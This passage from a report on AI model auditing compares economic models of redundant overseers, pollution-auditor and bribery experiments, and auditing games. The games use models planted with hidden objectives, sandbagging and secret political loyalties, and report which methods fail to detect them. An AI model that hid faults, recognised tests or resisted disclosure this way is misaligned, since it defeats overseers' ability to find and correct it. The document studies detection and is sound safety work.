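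The two bodies can each end up searching one time in three. Each then finds the fault 20 per cent of the time, so a search by the other is worth 80 per cent of 60, or 48, which is exactly what it costs. Together they find the fault 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one body alone. Alternatively, one body always searches and the other never does, so the second adds nothing.

If a search cost only 20, each body would search whatever the other did, and together they would find the fault 84 per cent of the time. Duplication is therefore safer for cheap, routine tests than for the expensive searches where a second look would be most valuable. Stephenson acknowledges that a body concerned about its reputation may work harder when it has rivals, but he expects free riding to outweigh this in most cases.

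Free riding is a problem when the bodies' findings are substitutes, so that having one makes the other less valuable. Findings can also be complements, which make each other more valuable. In Stephenson's example, two pieces of information are worth 10 together, but either one alone is worth 3, and each costs 6 to acquire. A single body would have to spend 12 to gain 10, so it acquires neither. If there are two bodies and each expects the other to acquire one piece, both do so, because spending 6 raises the value from 3 to 10. But if each expects the other to do nothing, neither acquires anything, because spending 6 would gain only 3.

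A test result and a pattern of activations are complements when neither is suspicious alone but together they show that a model behaves well only under test. They are substitutes when either would expose the fault. Dividing auditing by method should therefore reduce auditors' effort least when no single method can establish the fault. But the work is then worth 10 only if someone receives both findings and understands them.

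Duplication also uses up limited capacity. Zajonc and Smoke, in *Redundancy in Task Assignments and Group Performance*, study how to distribute items among the members of a group so that at least one person remembers each item. Assigning an item to more people makes it more likely that someone will remember it, but also gives each person more to remember. Three auditing bodies with fixed staffs face the same trade-off if each has to repeat the others' work.

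### What the decision rule can and cannot do

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising reviewers who make mistakes. Let p be the chance that one reviewer accepts a project. If either of two reviewers can accept it, the chance of acceptance is 1 − (1 − p)². If both must accept it, the chance is p². The first chance is larger by 2p(1 − p), for bad projects as well as good ones. With the same reviewers, changing the rule can therefore reduce wrong acceptances only by increasing wrong rejections, or the reverse.

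If the project is the release of an AI model, requiring both reviewers to accept is the one-report rule. The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on what usually causes disagreement. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 models are faulty, and that two bodies, working independently, each catch 60 per cent of faulty models and wrongly object to 10 per cent of sound ones. The bodies will disagree about 24 of the faulty models and 171 of the sound ones. The one-report rule stops all 195, which is worthwhile if releasing a faulty model does more than about seven times as much harm as holding up a sound one.

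Rules between the two extremes are also possible. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) work out how many members of a committee should have to agree. With three bodies of the same accuracy, requiring two reports would catch about 65 per cent of faults and hold up about 3 per cent of sound models, compared with 94 and 27 per cent under the one-report rule. The intermediate rule is attractive when all three bodies examine the same things, but it fails, as the unanimity rule does, when only one method can reveal the fault.

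These figures assume that reviewers are equally strict under every rule. In a 1985 draft of their article, Sah and Stiglitz let the reviewers choose how strict to be. When both must accept a project, each sets a lower bar, because the other will also check it. When either can accept it alone, each sets a higher bar, because nobody will check an acceptance and some of the projects have already been rejected by the other.

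Which rule is better can depend on whether reviewers adjust their standards. If standards are fixed, requiring both reviewers to accept a project becomes more attractive relative to letting either accept it as the proportion of bad projects rises. But in a simple case where reviewers adjust their standards, letting either accept is better when bad projects outnumber good ones.

The lower bar is the more worrying result for AI auditors. A reviewer can reasonably be a little less strict if the next reviewer will look for the same faults. But testers who pass a doubtful model because another body will study its internals may be relying on a check that can't find the faults they missed.

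### How many faults all three miss

Suppose that behavioural testing misses 40 per cent of faults, interpretability work misses 50 per cent and log review misses 60 per cent. If their errors are independent, all three miss

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12,

or 12 per cent of faults. If the errors are correlated, the figure could be as high as 40 per cent. It cannot be higher, because testing finds the other 60 per cent by itself. At 40 per cent, every fault that testing misses also escapes the other two methods, and they add nothing.

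The truth could easily lie between these figures. If 20 faults in every 100 are invisible to all three methods, and errors on the other 80 are independent, the methods must miss 20, 30 and 40 of those 80 to keep the same overall rates. All three then miss about 4 of the 80 as well as the 20 invisible faults. The total is about 24, twice as many as simple multiplication gives.

The three methods could also miss fewer faults together than they would if their misses were independent. If each is good at finding what the others miss, they might jointly miss none, even with the same individual rates. This is the best argument for using different methods, but it can't be checked from the individual rates alone. Someone has to try all three on the same set of faults and see which faults they all miss.

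Adding more bodies has diminishing returns. Sah (1991) discusses a theorem about building reliable systems from unreliable parts, and points out that complete reliability would take infinitely many parts, and so infinite money. Five independent bodies that each missed 40 per cent of faults would together miss about 1 per cent. But if no available method could detect 20 per cent of faults, even a hundred bodies would miss them.

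### Combining weak evidence

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a reviewer tells the next one only whether a project seems good or bad, not how close the decision was. That can be a serious loss of information when several bodies each have weak evidence of the same fault.

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of having a certain fault, and the government will delay its release only if the chance reaches 50 per cent. Three bodies each use a different method, and each finds evidence that is three times as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19. One piece of evidence raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent. Because this is well short of 50 per cent, each body stays silent.

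If the three pieces of evidence are independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The odds are then 27 to 19, a probability of about 59 per cent, and the government should delay the release. Each body could therefore honestly report that it had found insufficient reason for delay, even though their combined evidence was sufficient. The one-report rule wouldn't help, because no body would give a warning. The bodies have to pass on their evidence even when it doesn't change their own verdict.

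A lower threshold would make pooling less important. The 50 per cent threshold makes sense if missing a fault is as bad as delaying a sound model. If missing a fault is seven times as bad, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent, and each body's 14 per cent is enough by itself to justify a delay. But about six in seven of those delays would be unnecessary, and pooling would still help identify them.

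Whoever combines the evidence also needs to know about searches that found nothing. Suppose each kind of evidence turns up 60 per cent of the time when the fault exists and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Finding the evidence triples the odds of a fault, as before, and failing to find it halves them. If two bodies find evidence and the third looks and finds nothing, the probability of a fault is about 19 per cent, but someone who heard only from the first two would put it at 32 per cent.

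Multiplying the odds in this way is wrong if the findings share a source. For example, the testers and the log readers might both have relied on the company's description of a single incident. The three reports then contain only two independent pieces of evidence. The correct odds are 9 to 19, a probability of about 32 per cent rather than 59. A government that counted the incident twice would delay a release that its own standard allowed.

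Shared sources can also make a model look safer than it is. Three independent searches that find nothing reduce the 5 per cent chance to about 0.7 per cent. If all three rely on the same company data, they amount to one search, and the chance falls only to about 2.6 per cent.

A government can therefore miss a fault because nobody combined the findings, or exaggerate one because it counted the same finding twice. Intelligence agencies have made both mistakes. To avoid them, whoever combines the evidence needs to know what each body found, where the evidence came from and what the body concluded. This takes time and skill. Sah and Stiglitz point out that two people who can each absorb a given amount of information in a month aren't equivalent to one person who can absorb twice as much, because explaining things to each other takes effort and always loses some information.

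### The cost of sharing too early

If the bodies share everything from the start, they may stop judging independently. Once the testers have announced that a model is dangerous, an interpretability researcher may read an ambiguous pattern of activations as confirmation. Her report then adds no information, though it looks like a second finding. In the example above, someone who counted both reports would put the chance of a fault at 32 per cent, when the evidence supports only 14 per cent.

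Concern for reputation can make this worse. In a study by Ottaviani and Sorensen, cited by Beniers and colleagues, experts who speak in turn can herd because they care about how competent they seem.

Sharing evidence early can also remove the motive to keep looking. In Beniers and colleagues' model, two advocates search over two periods, and each sees what the other found in the first. If one has found evidence, the best the other can hope for is that the decision stays as it was. An advocate who is paid only for winning outright will stop searching. The government can keep him working by also paying him when the decision doesn't change, but then he will sometimes be paid without doing any work.

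They suggest having the advocates take turns, so that the government can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. This costs less, but it either takes longer or leaves less time for each search, which is a serious drawback if an audit lasts only two weeks.

The compromise suggested earlier to guard against bribery, in which each body files its report before seeing the others', would also keep their judgements independent. The bodies can then meet, compare results and decide where to look next. If they agree more after meeting, whoever combines their evidence should ask what new evidence changed their minds.

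## Experiments with human auditors and officials

The economic models assume that auditors report more honestly when they earn more by doing so, and that a second overseer makes corruption more expensive. Experiments with people strongly support the first assumption, but they suggest that two overseers may be easier to corrupt than one if the two have to agree and can talk to each other.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

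The best evidence on auditor pay comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

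Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, although the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, and could take on no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly US$480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator did not follow them up.

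The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained. Engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class, made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

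Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler gases, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

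Advance notice may explain some of that gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so even an honest auditor might have found less pollution than a college that arrived unannounced. AI auditors face the same difficulty when a model recognises a test. However, plants' emissions vary too much for cleaning up to have put so many of them just under the limit, and advance notice would not explain why audits cost less than the measurements they required.

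The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5, but did not end misreporting. For particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants. The new rules also did not reduce the share of plants that avoided audits. About 30 per cent of plants under the new rules submitted no report in each year, much the same as under the old ones.

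About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from cleaner wastewater, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few very high readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations.

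The proportion of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. So honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Making AI assessors more honest would probably also achieve little if a company could release its model regardless of what they reported.

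### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Plants under the new rules got random appointment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure depends on the others. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random appointment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Even with random appointment, the old fee would not have covered the cost of the work. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

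The accuracy bonus began a year after the other new rules, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That suggests the bonus worked, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They introduced it by showing auditors how their first-year readings scored, so auditors may have reacted partly to learning how closely they were being checked. The number of audit firms working under the new rules also rose from 18 to 27, which could have changed the average report.

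The experiment helps to distinguish dishonesty from lack of skill, because nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. They evidently knew how to find violations, and reported more of them when their income no longer depended on the plant. This also makes it unlikely that the new rules simply attracted better auditors. The difference within firms could more easily be due to chance in the smaller set of readings that the colleges rechecked.

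### Two officials who have to agree

Anti-corruption guides often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a decision. One honest official is then enough to stop a corrupt decision, as under the one-report rule. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle with 192 participants at the University of Munich, who each earned between €4 and €25, plus €4 for turning up.

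In the simplest version, a briber and an official each start a round with 12 units, worth 5 cents each. The briber can send the official any amount up to 12, and the experimenter triples it. The official can reject the bribe, accept it and do the briber a favour, or accept it and do nothing. The favour costs the official 4 units and gives the briber 16. It also takes 24 units from participants elsewhere in the room or, in some sessions, from a donation to the charity Doctors without Borders. With a bribe of 5, for example, both end the round with 23 units if the official does the favour. If the official keeps the money and does nothing, she ends with 27 and the briber with 7, but the briber might not pay her again. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned corruption.

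When two officials decided together, each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for a minute. If they then failed to agree, the choice that blocked the corrupt deal prevailed. Schikora ran one version in which each official received the full tripled bribe, so that each had the same incentives as a single official, and another in which they split it.

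| Who decided | Average bribe (units) | Corrupt deals completed | Average earnings after harm from others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One official, one briber | 3.18 | 25% | €13.13 |
| Two officials deciding separately, two bribers | 3.16 | 25% | €12.72 |
| Two officials jointly, each receiving the full bribe | 3.58 | 47% | €7.32 |
| Two officials jointly, splitting each bribe | 4.15 | 42% | €9.40 |

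If each member of a pair had independently agreed to a corrupt deal 25 per cent of the time, both would have agreed about 6 per cent of the time. Even if they had always made the same choice, the figure would have been 25 per cent. Correlated judgement alone therefore cannot explain the result. Deciding together seems to have made officials more willing to complete the deal, though the larger bribes may also have contributed.

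The voting records show that the extra corruption arose after the first vote. Both officials chose the corrupt option at that vote in 24 per cent of cases when each received the full bribe, and in 22 per cent when they split it. Had those votes been final, corruption would have been about as common as with one official. But pairs that disagreed at first went on to complete the corrupt deal 73 per cent of the time when each received the full bribe and 53 per cent when they split it, even though the reluctant official could have blocked it by holding out.

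Schikora attributes this to the kind of argument that persuades people in a group. Of the 132 statements that officials typed to each other, 56 per cent contained arguments about how to earn more from the briber, and only about 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. Pairs were more likely than single officials to return the favour for a large bribe and somewhat less likely to do so for a small one, which in effect taught the briber to pay well.

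The single officials did better partly because the game treats an official who takes a bribe and does nothing in return as having prevented a corrupt deal. So some of their better record reflects cheating the briber rather than honesty. An AI company paying an assessor to stay silent would have less reason to fear being cheated, because it can see whether the assessor publishes the finding.

The game also does not test the main economic argument for several overseers, that silencing them all may cost more than it is worth. When each official received the full bribe, a second official cost the briber nothing extra. When the officials split it, average bribes were about 30 per cent higher than with one official, as the models would predict. But a successful bribe was always profitable, because the favour was worth 16 units and nobody could pay more than 12.

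### Whether the overseers can talk

Later experiments suggest that communication affects whether requiring people to agree reduces corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two bribers, rather than two officials, to agree before paying a bribe. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, points out that these bribers could not talk to each other, unlike Schikora's officials. She also describes an experiment in China and Germany in which groups of three replaced single bribers and officials. They could talk, and requiring them to agree did not reduce corruption.

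Horten's own experiment, a student project at the University of Passau with 177 participants, tested communication directly. In each of five rounds, a firm could offer two officials a bribe. If both accepted, the firm's payoff rose from 6 to 12 and each official's from 2 to 4. If either refused, nobody gained anything. Participants received snacks instead of money, and the experimenter tore up a blank sheet of paper to represent the harm to society.

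Individual officials accepted about half the bribes whether or not they could talk, but talking helped them coordinate. Both accepted 25 per cent of the time without communication, as expected if they decided independently, and 41 per cent of the time when they could chat for 30 seconds beforehand. If a lone official would also have accepted half the bribes, adding a second who decided separately would have halved corruption, and letting the two talk would have reversed most of that reduction.

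This evidence is weak because Horten's experiment had no version with a single official, the stakes were trivial, and her statistical test treated repeated decisions by the same people as independent. Still, it fits Schikora's voting records, where the second official also stopped being an obstacle once the two could revise their choices together.

Separate decisions do not always protect against corruption either. Chen, Jiang and Villeval (2016), in *The Tragedy of Corruption*, studied officials who all risked punishment if too many took bribes. Honest officials disappeared over time, and both firms and officials earned less than they would have without corruption. Smaller groups with a higher chance of punishment took fewer bribes, but this did not solve the problem. An official who expects the others to take bribes faces much of the risk anyway, so gains little by refusing alone.

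### From factories and laboratories to AI assessors

The Gujarat experiment changed who appointed, paid and checked the auditor, while Schikora changed how many officials had to agree. Neither divided the work by method. Schikora's officials had the same information and made the same decision. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same procedures, so a large difference between the two sets of readings was a reason for suspicion.

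A government that divided AI auditing by method would lose that kind of check unless it duplicated some of the work. To copy the Gujarat rechecks, it would need a second team to repeat a random sample of the work within each method. This could be fairly cheap for standard tests and log reviews, and in one respect easier than in Gujarat, because a stored version of a model does not change from day to day as a factory's emissions do. Rechecking interpretability work would be much harder because its evidence is less clear-cut than a pollution reading. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could then reward the first team for guessing the second team's findings.

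Random appointment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and auditors offered more capacity than the experiment could use. If only a handful of organisations can assess an advanced AI model, a company will soon be assigned the same ones again, and barring one for poor work will leave a serious gap. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than one year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. This probably applies to AI companies, but a longer appointment also gives the company and the assessor more time to develop the mutually profitable relationship that Schikora saw over ten rounds.

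The Gujarat plants also differed from AI companies. They were small or medium-sized, with less than about US$2 million of capital each, and the regulator could have their electricity cut off. Under central payment, an AI assessor would no longer depend on the company for fees, but it would still depend on the company for access to models. The gains might also be smaller, because few auditing systems are likely to be as bad as Gujarat's, where the usual price of a report did not cover the cost of the measurements. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American experience shows this incentive is not enough without regulatory oversight.

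It is harder to say how far the laboratory results apply to professional assessors. Their careers and legal duties give them more to lose from taking a bribe than someone playing for a few euros in an afternoon, but they may also have much more to gain from staying on good terms with a company. In the original version of the bribery game, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) found that a small chance of losing all one's earnings significantly reduced corruption, while harm to other people had no apparent effect. Schikora replaced that risk with a small fixed cost, which may have made corruption more attractive than it would be to a professional.

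I expect the persuasion effect to carry over better than the bribery rates, since it needs only a shared interest and a requirement to agree. Several AI assessors that all wanted continued access to a company's models would share that interest. If they also had to issue a single verdict, the others could persuade an assessor that had doubts, and the government might never learn that they had disagreed. Separate reports would at least leave a record of the doubts.

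Even the Gujarat reforms might weaken over time. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they were checking. This could happen sooner in AI auditing, because the people qualified to recheck an assessor's work may be the assessor's former colleagues.

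## Experiments that compare methods of auditing AI models

The benefit of dividing audits by method depends on whether behavioural tests, internal access and records reveal different faults. Experiments on AI models can show this, whereas the experiments with human auditors and officials could not. Researchers plant a fault in a model, give investigators different kinds of access and record who finds it.

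### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and others who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that researchers usually judge an auditing tool by how much more often an investigator succeeds with it than without it.

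Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that grades a model's answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams with different levels of access looked for the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that questioning the model alone never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders could recover the aim. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that breaks a model's activations into parts, called features, that people can often name.

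*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) also credits the teams' success to inspecting these features. But sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and a contest between four teams over one model can't show how much each technique contributed. People also can't play again once they know the answer, so later researchers have mostly used AI agents as investigators, because agents can start afresh each time.

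*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's game, which involved sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in that game. Sandbagging is hard for testers to detect because a model that can't solve a problem and one that is hiding its ability may give the same wrong answer.

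### Secrets that the right prompt reveals

Clever prompting did better in other games. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed encoded instructions, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender, which it had learned in training. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret.

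The most effective methods needed no access to the model's internals. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model finish it. In user sampling, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because training it to keep secrets in its replies may not affect what it writes as the user. These methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the coded instructions and the user's gender, but did much worse with the secret word.

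Internal tools also helped when investigators asked the model directly about its secret, though they helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. When the model had to use the secret to answer ordinary questions, the same tools improved guesses about the secret considerably in most settings. An interpretability body therefore needs prompts that trigger the behavior it is looking for, and testers are most likely to have them.

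Prefilling counts as black-box access because the investigator sees only text. However, it requires more than an ordinary chat window, and a company could refuse to allow it. A testing body that couldn't use prefilling would lose one of its best methods while still officially having black-box access.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Sheshadri's team planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that displayed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

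The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model released in October 2025. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because a company would soon stop listening to a real auditor who made nine false accusations for each correct one, and the government probably would too.

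The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. Adding prefilling, user sampling or text completion (giving the model raw text to continue, outside any chat) made almost no difference, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all. When a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, its success rate rose to 51.6 per cent with prefilling, 53.2 per cent with user sampling and 58.0 per cent with text completion. The gain therefore came from using the tools well, which supports the case for specialists.

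Text completion worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. This may be because continuing a document resembles the training that introduced the flaw. Flaws that arose in other ways might be harder to expose.

Internal tools had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting faults, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with internal tools than with conversation alone. The most harmful tool adjusted a model's activations to make its answers more honest. It reduced the success rate across all models to 22.3 per cent, because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

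The stronger training also caused correlated error. Among models that had learned from conversations and then received this training, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. Nine of the 12 added tools made the agent less successful than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Bodies with different methods could have done little to help one another audit these models. Ordinary training that penalises admissions of bad behaviour might have a similar effect, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

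### Models that explain themselves badly

Testers can sometimes ask a model why it did something, and its answer may make internal access look unnecessary. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how truthful the models' explanations were. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten facts. They taught some models to explain the rule correctly and others to cite irrelevant facts, and gave the rest no training in explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others.

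| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

The table gives the share of correct predictions, each accurate to within about two percentage points. Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected a decision. The logit lens translates activations from partway through the network into words. Asking the model worked best when it told the truth, and relevance patching did when it didn't. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit in any group.

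Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason. More than half of the variation in relevance patching scores reflected whether the model's rule used a fact. Logit lens scores depended far more on which fact was involved than on whether the model acted on it. Similarly, the pattern of activations in this report's opening example, which appeared whenever someone tested the model, may show that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use without showing that the distinction affects its behavior.

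Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much internal evidence can help. Let I be the information that it provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the investigator already knows from the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new case. For an investigator who makes the best possible use of everything, the gain in accuracy satisfies

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(I ÷ 2).

If I is 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If I is zero, internal access adds nothing, even if its findings look impressive. The formula also means that extra evidence can't hurt an ideal investigator. The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment did worse with some tools because it was far from ideal, and human auditors with too much to read might also do worse with more evidence.

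Relevance patching helped most when the investigator had little other evidence. When the investigator had seen only three decisions and explanations were missing or misleading, patching improved accuracy by about 10 points. This improvement shrank as the investigator saw more decisions. Internal access may therefore be most valuable in a short audit, although testers who can choose their own questions would probably learn more from ten decisions than this investigator did from ten random ones.

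### How the planted flaw affects the result

All of these comparisons depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. Cywiński and colleagues found that training two kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, as they had done in an earlier draft, left traces of the secrets in the models' activations. This made internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

Szablewski and colleagues ran a systematic test with 61 small models. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about as often under each method. They tried to find the quirks with tools that examine a model's internals, including activation oracles, which are models trained to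 answer questions about another model's activations.

The same quirk could be easy or hard to find, depending on how the model had acquired it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers trained a different model to imitate the first one's answers, the oracles succeeded only 16.3 per cent of the time, although the imitators displayed the quirks about as often. The oracles succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, which is probably closer to how real faults arise.

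This experiment also gives some evidence that different methods find different things. An investigator who read the models' answers to unrelated questions learned almost nothing about most of the quirks, while internal tools could sometimes reveal them from the same kind of question. However, Szablewski and colleagues deliberately looked for models whose answers revealed little, and excluded some whose answers revealed too much. A tester who happened to ask about dinner might also have noticed the Italian food quirk from the answers alone.

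Comparing a model's activations with those of an earlier version without the quirk generally gave the best results. Szablewski and colleagues warn that many advanced models have no natural version to compare with. A company may have many earlier versions, but an interpretability body would need the company to hand over one without the fault, and perhaps neither would know which one that was.

Planted flaws can also make internal tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the models from Zhong and colleagues' experiment by a gentler method. The original models had kept only 85.7 per cent of their base model's conversation score, and their written reasoning had become noticeably unnatural. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in *Pando* may partly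 reflect damage to the models. But this is only a correlation, and the retraining changed several things at once.

These biases work in opposite directions, so raising or lowering all the results would not correct for them. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether a tool that helps to find planted behaviours will also help to find those that arise naturally. The success rates therefore poorly predict how often a real audit would succeed. The finding that no method is best on every kind of model is more reliable, because it recurs across experiments with different models and flaws.

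### Training records and records of use

Lamerton and Roger provide the clearest case of records revealing something that tests missed. They trained models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of conversations with such users. They almost never did it for other politicians or with users who didn't hold such views.

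Lamerton and Roger tried five kinds of black-box test, giving investigators different amounts of advance knowledge. Investigators who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never detected it, nor did those who also knew what triggered it. When they knew which politician the model was loyal to, they detected the loyalty 0 to 17 per cent of the time, depending on the test and the size of the model. An automated auditor that knew both the politician's name and the trigger saw loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before it was trained to be loyal, so these results could also be false alarms.

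Reading the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each of several sets of training data and rated how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was harmful training material, the monitor gave its top rating to seven, five of which were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, it gave its top rating to three, one of which was harmful. A random hundred would contain about 12 harmful conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the monitor probably missed more than half of them, but an auditor needs only one good lead to start an investigation.

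This suggests that whoever audits a model should see its training data. That access offers little protection if the company itself planted the loyalty, because it could remove the evidence before handing over the data. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to plant a loyalty using data that looks innocent. They did not test tools that examine a model's internals, so their results can't show whether an interpretability body would have caught what the testers missed.

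Training records also allowed the monitor to find the harmful conversations before anyone used the model, whereas a deployment log would show the loyalty only after a real user had triggered it. Someone reading the log wouldn't have to guess the trigger, but by then the model might already have encouraged a user to commit violence. Investigators in these experiments had no records of real use, so the experiments can't show how many faults missed by tests before release would later appear in logs.

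### The argument for wider access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need access to a model's internals and to information about how the company built it, because queries alone reveal too little. Testers who can only query a model can't examine the filters separately from the model, for example, and they can't trust its account of its own reasoning. With access to internals, testers can also use gradient-based searches to find harmful prompts that look like gibberish, which a person or a black-box search would be very unlikely to find.

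Later results support much of this. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, predictions were worse with misleading explanations than with none, and gradients helped. Casper and colleagues also noted that auditors had found hateful and abusive material in widely used training datasets, and Lamerton and Roger's results strengthen the case for inspecting training data.

The evidence for interpretability tools is weaker. Sparse autoencoders helped to find a few planted behaviours but failed on most, and the logit lens often added nothing. These results are compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who called the methods imperfect and wanted auditors to have them as well as black-box tests. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't test two of the main uses Casper and colleagues had in mind for white-box access, which were using gradients to search for harmful prompts and training a model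 further to bring back a hidden ability.

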